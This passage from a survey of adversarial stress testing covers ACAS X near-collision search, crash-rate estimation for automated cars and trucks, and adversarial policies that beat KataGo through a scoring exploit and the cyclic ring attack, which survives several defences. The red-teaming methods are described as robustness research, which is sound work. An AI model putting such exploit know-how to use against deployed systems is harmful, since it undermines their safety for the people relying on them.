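The square root gives a bonus to seeds that the search has rarely tried. There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the search adds new ones slowly. With the settings in the aircraft study, a point visited 100 times has about 25 seeds, so most visits reuse a seed already tried there. Neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances (seed 41 might produce a gentle turn and seed 42 a steep dive), so the search cannot improve a disturbance in small steps, as it could if it set the turn directly.

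### Near-collisions under ACAS X

The software under test was ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), which the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing. It tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the current climb or descent. Its predecessor, TCAS, has been in wide use since the mid-1990s and follows hand-written rules.

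ACAS X looks up its advice in a table. Katz and colleagues explain that its designers computed the table by dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of a possible collision and works backwards. For each combination of relative altitude, vertical speeds, previous advice and time left, the table gives the expected penalty for every available instruction. A collision has a very high penalty, while an alert or a change of instruction has a small one, which discourages needless alerts. In flight, ACAS X averages these penalties over all the positions consistent with its sensor readings and picks the instruction with the lowest average penalty. This policy comes from an optimization and is not a neural network, although researchers have since compressed such tables into neural networks and proved properties of those networks.

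Lee and colleagues counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, where two aircraft come within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Katz and colleagues estimated that fewer than one in ten of these events are actual collisions.

For encounters between two aircraft, the researchers drew 100 starting arrangements from a statistical model of American air traffic, favouring those likely to lead to a near-collision. Both aircraft carried ACAS X and had perfect sensors. The pilots always obeyed its instructions, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The learner controlled how they flew otherwise and had 2,000 episodes for each arrangement. For encounters between three aircraft, the researchers placed the aircraft on a circle, heading for its centre. They also searched for near-collisions that happen with one system but not the other.

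| Search | Starting arrangements | Arrangements with a near-collision |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | 18 |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | 25 |
| Fails with ACAS X but not with TCAS | 2,700 | 10 |
| Fails with TCAS but not with ACAS X | 2,700 | 22 |

In the other 82 two-aircraft arrangements, either no near-collision was possible or the search missed it, and the result does not show which.

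Several of the near-collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting, so the pilot climbed from below the other aircraft instead of from above it. Others required a pilot to maneuver sharply against the instruction before obeying it, or to dive toward an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Lee and colleagues judged these extremely rare in practice.

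One of the three-aircraft failures was more useful to the developers. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, one may receive conflicting messages. It then stays level while the others fly around it. In the failures the search found, all three received conflicting messages and followed the same instruction, so none of them moved out of the way. The ACAS X team already knew of the problem and was working on it, as was the TCAS team.

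To compare ACAS X with TCAS, the search runs two simulators on the same seeds and rewards the learner when one system fails and the other doesn't. ACAS X avoids unnecessary alerts by alerting later than TCAS, but this leaves less time to respond when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. Some of the ten arrangements in which only ACAS X failed involved such fast climbs or descents. Developers can use this kind of search to check whether a new version has weaknesses that the old one didn't.

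Lee and colleagues also gave tree search and random testing the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while random testing found none. Random testing was still useful for ACAS X, because on a much larger scale it supplied the estimates of risk. In nearly six million simulated encounters, the probability of a near-collision was 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X and 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS. In another set of 75 million encounters, the probabilities were 3.6 and 4.4 in 10,000, respectively.

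### What acceptance rested on

RTCA, an American aviation standards organization, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. The searches were a small part of the evidence. Katz and colleagues describe 15 months of tuning, in which the developers alternately simulated encounters and adjusted the system. The traffic models used in such simulations came from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

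The developers also flew 279 scripted encounters with real aircraft, keeping a safe distance throughout. These flights exposed problems with alerts and provided data for checking the simulators, but the developers did not intend them to prove that the system was safe. Even if the flights had been random samples of real encounters, 279 runs without a failure would only put an upper bound of about 1.1% on the failure probability, by the rule of three.

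In a further evaluation, pilots flew with ACAS X in ordinary traffic across the United States for nine months. This led to changes in the alerts that warn of nearby aircraft and in the software that tracks those aircraft. Manufacturers who build the system into their equipment must also show regulators that it meets the published requirements. In service, the system broadcasts a report each time it instructs a pilot to manoeuvre, and researchers and regulators collect these reports to look for problems that testing missed.

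### From finding accidents to estimating their rate

Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, applied adaptive stress testing to a version of ACAS X for small drones. Their trained adversary produced a near-collision in 97% of runs, using reduced limits of 15 feet vertically and 50 feet horizontally to define one. This percentage measures how reliably the adversary can cause near-collisions and gives almost no information about how often drones would come that close in ordinary flight.

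To estimate the failure probability, they mix the adversary's choices with ordinary disturbances and correct for the difference by importance sampling. They tried this on a simplified runway problem whose exact failure probability is 4.0 × 10^−13. Ten million runs gave an estimate of 3.3 × 10^−13, with a standard error of 1.4 × 10^−13. Random testing would take about 2.5 trillion runs on average to produce one failure.

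For automated cars, Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to find likely accidents in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). Most of the simulated vehicles drive as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car under test, with a probability set by a trained neural network. Importance sampling then corrects the estimated crash rate for the added dangerous moves.

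The network's reward for an episode x is

r(x) = −I(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · [P(x)/b(x)],

where I(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the episode's probability in ordinary traffic, q(x) is its probability under the traffic policy in training, and b(x) is its probability under a fixed policy that generates the training episodes. Averaged over those episodes, b cancels out, and what remains is minus the sum of I(x)P(x)²/q(x). Apart from a constant, this is minus the variance of the crash-rate estimate. The highest reward therefore goes to the traffic that makes the estimate most precise, which is not necessarily the traffic that causes the most crashes.

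Feng and colleagues also tried generating the training episodes with the traffic policy itself. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the resulting tests underestimated the crash rate.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly for this task because nearly all driving is uneventful and provides no information about crashes. Feng and colleagues discard every time step when no crash is close and link the remaining ones. In a simpler experiment, where the aim was only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data made no progress.

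In the basic simulation, a car drives 400 metres on a two-lane highway and crashes about once in 6 million runs. Estimating this rate to within 30% took 190 million runs in ordinary traffic but 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The reduction was similar at a busy simulated roundabout. These figures don't include the effort of training the traffic, though the same traffic also worked for a second driving system without retraining.

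The researchers compared the two estimates using 234 million runs in ordinary traffic. At the measured rate, those runs contain only about 37 crashes, which is enough to roughly confirm the overall rate but provides very little data for comparing the estimates for each type of crash.

They also tested a real car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which sent their positions to the car. This tests how the physical car responds, but a model still determines how the other drivers behave.

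Another method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation, estimates the crash probability while still learning to cause crashes. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, keep a running estimate v(s) of the probability that a crash will follow from each situation s. After each step, the method makes a disturbance more probable if it led to a situation with a higher v, and less probable if it led to one with a lower v. If v were exact, every episode would end in a crash and every crash would have a weight equal to the true crash probability, so a single episode would be enough to estimate it.

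They tested the method on a simulated left turn across the path of one other vehicle, with a true crash probability of 1.7 in a million. The estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes, whereas random testing would need about 1.76 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. But over five repetitions the estimate averaged 2.8 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, so it gives the order of magnitude at best.

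A version of the cross-entropy method made a more dangerous error by estimating the crash probability as practically zero, although it caused crashes even more often than the new method. It probably concentrated on a few kinds of crash and missed the others. As with the failure predictors for the humanoid, an adversary that is good at causing failures can still give a falsely reassuring estimate.

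### A commercial truck

Most of these experiments used simple driving software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial driverless truck from Torc Robotics. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while the adversary adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple driver model common in research crashed in 40% of random runs. The commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 random runs, which gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on its failure probability in this scenario.

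The two search methods tried were adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling. The latter repeatedly generates sequences of errors, keeps the most dangerous 30% and retrains its generator on them.

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.023 |
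| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.518 |

Adaptive stress testing also needed 1,000 training runs, which took about nine hours and cost roughly $11 at the same rate. At these prices, finding accidents in a commercial planner does not seem expensive, at least when the tester can control the sensor errors.

But the collisions from adaptive stress testing, which took less computation to find, were less informative. They mostly followed one pattern of errors and were far less probable than those from diffusion-based sampling, even though adaptive stress testing is supposed to find the most likely failure. Warner and colleagues' tuning may partly explain the low probability, since a heavier penalty for episodes without a collision produced more collisions but less probable ones. The diffusion method found only nine collisions. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder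 than it physically could. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner, so its developers can fix those by changing the software.

### Training on the failures

Developers can also run such a search during training, so that the policy trains on situations where it currently fails. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, used this method to train simulated ships to follow the international rules on giving way, which they wrote as precise conditions. For example, once two ships have been on crossing courses for a minute, the one that must give way has 75 seconds to turn by at least 20 degrees.

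For each run, the simulator computes how far the ship in training was from breaking the rule, and the search changes the other ship's movements to reduce this margin. The other ship must also obey the rules, so that any violation is the fault of the ship in training. Each round of training adds 16 new encounters to the pool that this ship practises on.

On encounters found by this kind of search, a ship with ordinary training followed the rules in 35.9% of the cases where they applied, while ships trained on the search's results did so in at least 71.7%. This comparison favours the second group, because the test encounters came from the pools those ships had trained on. On randomly generated encounters, which if anything favour the ship with ordinary training, compliance was 78.3% for that ship and at least 89.2% for the others.

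However, the ships then reached their destinations less often, in about 45% of the random encounters instead of 75%. Lowering the failure rate can therefore make a policy worse at its task, and a developer who looked only at rule violations would miss this. The experiments also involved only two ships at a time, because the rules can contradict one another when there are more.

### What the simulator leaves out

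Every probability in these studies depends on the simulator's model of disturbances. When Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, they mean that it agrees on average with the result of random testing in simulated ordinary traffic. If simulated drivers cut in front of other cars half as often as real drivers do, both estimates are wrong in the same way, and more runs will not reveal the error.

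A simulator may also rule out a kind of accident. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an instruction from air traffic control that conflicted with TCAS's. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, pilots always obey the collision avoidance system after a short delay, so no search of it could find this accident. The simulator also leaves out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft, so sudden dives towards another aircraft are probably too common in it.

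Another difficulty is that errors can persist. Adaptive stress testing usually treats the disturbances at different time steps as independent, but Katz and colleagues note that errors in an aircraft's measured bearing are correlated over time. Suppose a sensor misplaces a vehicle at 1% of time steps. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 10^−20, and the search will assign almost no probability to a crash that needs them. If every error lasts exactly ten steps, one begins at about one step in 1,000, so the true chance of ten in a row starting at a given step is about 0.1%.

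Warner and colleagues assumed the truck's sensor errors were the largest that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring them. They argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is a reasonable way to avoid measuring every sensor, but limiting the size of errors doesn't limit how long they last.

A wrong model does less harm when the aim is to find faults. The conflicting messages among three aircraft are a real defect whatever their exact probability, and engineers can confirm the defect by reading the logic. The failure still has to be possible, which is why *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving software, requires plausible behaviour from the other vehicles as well as numerous and varied failures.

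Researchers can check parts of the model against real traffic. CCAT, a transport research centre that helped to fund the work of Feng and colleagues, says in its announcement *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time of AV* that sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit record the movements of cars and pedestrians for the simulations. Such recordings show how people normally drive and how often they have near misses, but they contain few crashes, so the simulator has to extrapolate to model crashes.

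Crash records from driverless cars now provide a more direct check. Feng and colleagues had to cite how often human drivers took over from test cars in California in 2021, a figure that critics considered biased. Waymo's driverless miles include about 180 injury crashes, enough to detect an error of much more than 15% in a simulator's predicted injury-crash rate for the same roads and software. Comparing overall rates would not show whether the simulator produces the right mix of crashes, because too many of one kind can offset too few of another.

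The check is weak for the worst accidents, because Waymo's cars have had only about three crashes with a serious injury or death. The record also covers many versions of the software and only the places where Waymo operates. A developer who wants to know whether next month's version is safe in a new city has to rely on a simulator that nobody has yet been able to check under those conditions.

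## Training opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

When an adversary controls traffic or sensor errors, testers have to ask whether its choices could occur on a real road. In a two-player game, the adversary can be the other player and make any legal move. A computer reproduces the rules of a board game exactly, so whatever beats the victim in the simulator also beats it in the real game.

*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes early experiments of this kind with simulated humanoids. OpenAI researchers had trained the victims by self-play, in which a policy improves by competing with copies of itself. In one game a runner tries to get past a blocker, in another a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, and in a third two sumo wrestlers try to knock each other out. Gleave's team stopped training each victim and used ordinary reinforcement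 learning to train an opponent against it, with a reward for winning. The opponent trained for less than 3% as many time steps as the victim.

The new opponents beat most of the victims, though they showed no skill at the games. The blocker and the goalkeeper flailed on the ground in positions that made the runner or kicker move badly, and never stood up or touched the victim. The sumo wrestler, which would have lost at once by falling, knelt in the middle of the arena.

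To find out why this worked, the researchers gave some victims a false view in which the opponent always stood at its usual starting point. These blinded victims did worse against normal opponents, as expected, but much better against the adversaries. The adversaries were therefore winning through what the victims observed, not by physically getting in their way. The results also undermine the assumption in self-play that a policy which beats its rivals is better overall, since the best policy depends on the opponent, as in rock-paper-scissors.

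Adversarial training made a victim robust to the adversary it trained against but slightly worsened its results against normal opponents. The researchers then attacked the retrained victim in the same way and found a new adversary, which won by tripping it up. That is a more ordinary way to win, so the victim had probably improved. But these humanoids were clumsy compared with people, and their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. Researchers could test that explanation by attacking Go programs, which play far better than any human.

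### Training against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public at the time. David Wu published KataGo as an open-source program in 2019. It learned by self-play, and its neural network has two main outputs for any position: a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, KataGo uses these outputs to explore possible continuations by Monte Carlo tree search, the method that Lee and colleagues used to find near-collisions. Go programmers measure this search in visits, which are roughly the positions explored per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

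In theory, self-play should leave little to exploit, because idealised versions of it converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. A policy's exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent does against it than against perfect play. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can compute KataGo's exploitability, but it must be above zero if any adversary wins more often than an opponent could against perfect play.

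Wang and colleagues call their training method victim-play. The adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. It has grey-box access, which means that it can run KataGo's network on any position but can't read the weights. It uses this access in its own tree search. Where the adversary is to move, the search follows the move with the highest value of

V + α · P · √(N − 1) / (1 + n),

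where V is the average result after that move and the rest is a bonus for rarely tried moves, with N, n and α in the roles of N, n and c in Lee and colleagues' search. The new factor is P, the probability that the adversary's own network gives the move. Where KataGo is to move, the search draws a move from KataGo's network. Ordinary self-play would use the adversary's own network here and so assume that the opponent thinks as it does. By querying the victim, the adversary can plan around KataGo's particular mistakes.

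This prediction takes little computation but is imperfect, because it leaves out KataGo's search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's full search at each of these points, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo makes. The final adversary did so well with the faster version that the more accurate one brought no improvement against victims with up to 128 visits. Above 128 visits, the more accurate version was too slow to test properly.

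An untrained network loses almost every game against KataGo, so it learns little about how to win. The adversary therefore started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger version whenever it won often enough. Once it reached the latest version, it played against that version as KataGo used more and more search.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. A game ends when both players pass, and under these rules a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left stones in areas that KataGo controlled, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won. KataGo had trained under these rules, and the researchers had switched off its options for playing in a human style. Some people nevertheless thought that KataGo was only following human custom, since human players would agree to remove such hopeless stones before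 counting.

This adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Its training took the equivalent of 20 days on one V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the patched KataGo for 2,223 GPU-days. This adversary exploited a weakness in how KataGo evaluates the board.

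In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. When a player fills the last empty crossing next to an opponent's group, they remove the whole group from the board.

The cyclic attack, as Wang and colleagues call it, begins when the adversary sets up a small group of stones and KataGo surrounds it. KataGo's stones form a ring, which the adversary then encloses from the outside. KataGo could easily save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which has few empty crossings left next to it. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary fills the last empty crossing next to the ring and captures it, which decides the game. For most of the game KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate falls sharply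 only one move before the capture.

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games. With only 50 games, the adversary's true win rate is uncertain, between about 58% and 84%, but even 58% is too high for more search to be a practical defence.

The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs whom KataGo would easily beat, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness. Wang and colleagues treat the losses to amateurs as part of the evidence, because a program that was simply better at Go would also beat KataGo without exploiting a particular flaw.

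KataGo's failure probability therefore depends almost entirely on the opponent. Go players had used the program for about three years as a training partner and to analyse games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the flaw in that time. No matter how many tests were run against ordinary opponents, the results would have suggested that no human could beat it.

### Other programs and human imitators

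Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a normal player of the adversary's strength would practically never win. The adversary's search was also still predicting KataGo's moves instead of those of the program it was playing.

People were much better at transferring the attack to other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program unconnected to the researchers. Pelrine won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players then used the attack against several more programs.

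Discovering the flaw took 2,223 GPU-days. A skilled player could then exploit it without any computation, even against programs whose networks the player had never been able to query.

### Defining robustness by the cost of an attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, propose three definitions of robustness for a game-playing policy. The first is training-compute robustness, the least computation needed to train an adversary that beats the policy reliably. For a victim π, they define its p-level as

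the minimum compute that trains an adversary to beat π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games,

where the adversary may use no more computation per move than π does. Here p is the largest share of games that the victim may still win, and not the failure probability of earlier sections. At the 50% level the adversary has to win half the games, and at the 10% level it has to win nine in ten, which can only cost as much or more. Dividing the result by the compute that went into training π gives a relative version.

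Experiments can only give an upper bound on this minimum. An adversary that wins 91% of games after 1,865 GPU-days of training shows that 1,865 GPU-days are enough, but another starting point, setting or algorithm might need only 100. A lower bound would require ruling out every possible way of training an adversary, including ways that nobody has invented. Search methods that need less compute do appear. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for example, contrasts the compute-intensive training of Go adversaries with MADRID, which looks for game settings in which a policy plays badly and trains no opponent.

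At the 50% level, robustness is at most the effort needed to train π, since a copy of π wins half its games against the original. An attacker who holds the weights can make that copy without any training, so every policy has zero white-box robustness at this level, even though a copy exposes no blunders. The definition is informative about white-box attackers only at stricter levels, where a copy no longer wins often enough.

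Tseng and colleagues' second definition, inference-compute robustness, is based on how fast the victim's win rate against the adversary rises as the victim searches more before each move. They compare this with how fast its win rate rises against a copy of itself whose amount of search stays fixed. If the victim needs much more extra search to beat the adversary than to beat its copy, it can't easily correct its mistakes by searching more.

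The third definition, human robustness, compares the policy's decisions with a person's and doesn't involve compute. An all-knowing observer may hand some of the policy's decisions to a person of ordinary skill, and the policy is human-robust if there is no point at which that person would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. Because the observer chooses when to hand over, the person doesn't need to know in advance where the program will blunder, only what to do in that position. The word "intentionally" excludes lucky errors. For instance, some beginners hurry to capture stones that are already lost and might ruin the cyclic attack by accident.

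A definition of human robustness also has to specify the opponents. Otherwise an opponent could play perfectly against machines and resign as soon as it detected a human, and no program could pass. For Go, Tseng and colleagues consider the opponents that an attacker could train with a reasonable amount of compute and grey-box access. A program fails this test if it makes one clear blunder that an amateur would avoid, so a claim of human robustness is much easier to refute than a claim about the minimum resources an attack needs.

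### Three attempts at a defence

Since December 2022, KataGo's developer has started some of its self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

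Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two more of their own. Their adversaries always use 600 visits of search per move and a much smaller network than the victim's. The table's fourth column counts all of an adversary's training, including that of any earlier adversary it started from. The last column counts only the training after that point, calculated from the published GPU-days.

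| Defence | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | All training, as share of victim's | Last stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (June 2022) | 4,096 | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023), "gift" adversary | 512 | 91% | 6% | 5% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024), large-ring adversary | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | 0.7% |
| Nine rounds of training, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% | 4% |
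| Nine rounds of training, same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Nine rounds of training, ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% | 73% |

After a year of training that included hand-made positions, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary from an early checkpoint that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and it found a different attack. KataGo gives away two stones, apparently to recapture one, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. A group the adversary had lost then comes back to life. KataGo had trained with this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

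Another adversary still won 65% of games with rings at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the first adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero and the second's from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained a third adversary for 293 GPU-days. It builds a larger, longer ring, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its results were still improving when they stopped training it.

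The second defence alternates between training the victim and training the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, the victim trains until it copes with the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trains until it beats the new victim or its budget for the round runs out. With 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. Over the nine rounds, training the victim took 282 GPU-days and training the adversary took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

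The last adversary in the series still won 42% of games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a separate adversary without any games against the earlier victims, as an outside attacker would have to. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. All of these adversaries use some kind of ring. The rings differ in size, position and the shape of the group inside, but a human player who can stop one of these attacks can almost certainly stop the others. KataGo's network seems to learn each variant separately.

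KataGo's network was convolutional, so it processed the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for groups that form large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

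The transformer had the same weakness as KataGo. The original adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and after further training won 78% at 65,536 visits. In a constructed position on an 11-by-11 board, Black is winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Swapping one stone to break a ring of stones lowered the estimate to 1.7%, which is about right. At 2,048 visits, the transformer also judged the position with the ring intact correctly. The weakness appeared early in training and didn't fade as the program got stronger.

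This makes convolution an unlikely cause, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They now suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never try the moves that would reveal its error. Training against a varied population of opponents might help, but they did not test this.

### What the compute shares include

The shares in the table are not all comparable. The transformer's 467% is mostly due to how little compute the victim took to train, rather than to strong resistance. The transformer trained for only 563 GPU-days, a fortieth of what KataGo had needed by June 2022, while the adversary's total of 2,632 GPU-days includes the 2,223 that Wang and colleagues spent on attacking KataGo. The new training took 409 GPU-days, which is 73% of the victim's compute. A second transformer trained from scratch would take 100% of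 the victim's compute and should win about half its games against the first, so 467% is a loose upper bound on the compute needed for a 50% win rate.

A relative measure also changes when only the victim's training compute changes. If KataGo trains for another year and learns nothing about rings, the same attack becomes a smaller share of its training compute, and KataGo looks less robust. The measure also depends on how the victim's compute is estimated. Wang and colleagues put their attack at 14% of KataGo's training compute, while the table gives 10% because it uses Tseng and colleagues' later, higher estimate of that compute.

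For the nine-round defence, the victim's total training compute includes the compute used to train the adversaries it trained against. Including them fairly reflects what the defence required, but it makes each attack's compute look smaller in comparison. Without them, the ninth-round adversary's compute rises from 26% to about 33% of the victim's.

When the researchers found that a run had been badly configured, they reported the compute it would have used with the right settings. They reported 409 GPU-days for the adversary trained against the transformer, which actually used 711, and 563 for the transformer itself, which used 1,247. The shares also leave out failed attempts and the researchers' own time.

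The compute needed for an attack depends on where the attacker starts. An attacker starting from nothing has to train the whole chain of adversaries, but others can start from a published one. Training a published adversary further until it could defeat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 293 GPU-days, compared with 41,511 GPU-days to train that version of KataGo.

### Whether the defences helped

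One reading of Tseng and colleagues' results is that the defences made successful attacks harder to train. *Beyond the Board*, their own summary of the work, reports that the new attacks took more training compute than an attack on undefended KataGo. The effect is clearest when the victim searches a lot. Two adversaries beat the nine-round victim at 512 visits, but both won 5% of games or fewer at 4,096, and further training didn't help. The original adversary, trained in much the same way, had beaten undefended KataGo at ten million visits.

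At low search (256 visits), however, one of these adversaries was winning over 60% of games against the nine-round victim after 500 GPU-days of training. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to beat undefended KataGo. The defence also made the victim slightly weaker at normal Go. With equal search, the undefended version won 66% of games against it.

The evidence is stronger for the other reading, that the defences left the failure in place. Every defended program lost to some adversary, mostly through rings that an amateur could handle almost every time, so none of them is human-robust. The ninth-round adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against, so two separate programmes of adversarial training had left an overlapping weakness.

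Pelrine's attempts to copy the new attacks by hand fit both readings. One attack on the December 2023 version took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and the gift attack worked only when KataGo hardly searched. But the large-ring attack worked on the third attempt at 4,096 visits, and the transformer was the easiest to beat, even at 65,536 visits.

The nine rounds also show that an unsuccessful search for an adversary can be misleading. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their victims, so a developer who had stopped after round eight might have concluded that the defence was working. But the ninth-round adversary beat all of these victims, even when they used 4,096 visits, so the victims had been vulnerable all along and the earlier searches had got stuck. Progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original adversary also improved little for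 a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against strong search.

Nine rounds of repeated training did not come close to exhausting the variants of the attack, and finding attacks took most of the compute. Repairs took little compute, which could give a developer some hope. Repeated training might eventually exhaust the variants if there were only a limited number and each took little compute to find.

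### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo's developers have continued to work on such weaknesses. In April 2025, the project's *Extra Networks* page mentioned ongoing training to correct particular blind spots and misjudged positions. According to the project's update log, KataGo also added support for transformers in its 29 July 2026 release, and these are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier networks. Self-play began to switch to transformers in late August, and the strongest network is now a transformer.

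Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that changing the architecture alone won't remove the weakness. But their transformer had trained without any positions from cyclic attacks, so we can't infer from it how well the new networks would withstand them. No published study seems to have attacked the new networks yet. KataGo's own ratings come from about two million games among KataGo networks, so they would not reveal a weakness that those networks share.

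KataGo remains stronger than human players in ordinary play. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match this year in which Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a two-stone head start and extra time to make the contest roughly equal. Pelrine had beaten an earlier version of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone head start.

### Adversaries in cooperative games

In Go, whatever hurts the victim helps the adversary, so an adversary that plays to win also searches for the victim's weaknesses. This doesn't work when the players share a reward. If two robots have to carry a table together, an adversary trained to make the other robot fail can drop its end. The tester then learns nothing about the victim, because no partner could have succeeded.

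Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, use the term self-sabotage for an adversary that makes its team do badly whatever the victim does. In a small game like the one they use, the victim chooses A or B and its partner, the adversary, chooses C, D or E. The pair earns 1 for A with C or B with D, 0 for A with D or B with C, and −1 whenever the partner chooses E. An unconstrained adversary always chooses E, so the victim cannot improve the result by changing its behaviour.

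They solve this by requiring the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best possible reply to at least one policy a partner might have. Choosing E never qualifies, because C or D always earns more. Against a victim that always plays A, the adversary now chooses D, which would be the best reply to a partner who plays B. This exposes a real weakness, the victim's reliance on one convention. If the victim then trains against such adversaries, it learns to play A and B equally often, which earns at least 0.5 on average with any rational partner.

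The requirement changes nothing in a game like Go, because the adversary that does the most damage to the victim also wins most often against it, so it is already a best reply.

Imposing this condition directly on a neural network is hard, so Lauffer and colleagues add a third policy, the manipulator. The adversary trains with the manipulator as its partner, and its only objective is to maximise its reward in that pairing, which keeps it rational. The manipulator calculates how its behaviour will change what the adversary learns, and steers the adversary towards policies that do badly with the victim. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and pair the adversary with the victim.

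The adversary may do badly with the victim only because it has never encountered a similar agent. To limit this risk, the adversary also plays some training episodes with the victim, which contribute little to its reward. Lauffer and colleagues report that the method found non-trivial failures in already trained agents and avoided self-sabotage in several common test games.

Rationality in this sense is still a weak condition. Keeping to the left is a perfect response to other drivers who do the same, so the method could produce a driver who keeps left as an adversary for a car trained where everyone keeps right. The resulting crash would show that the car depends on a convention, but would add little to the failure probability if the car rarely meets such drivers.

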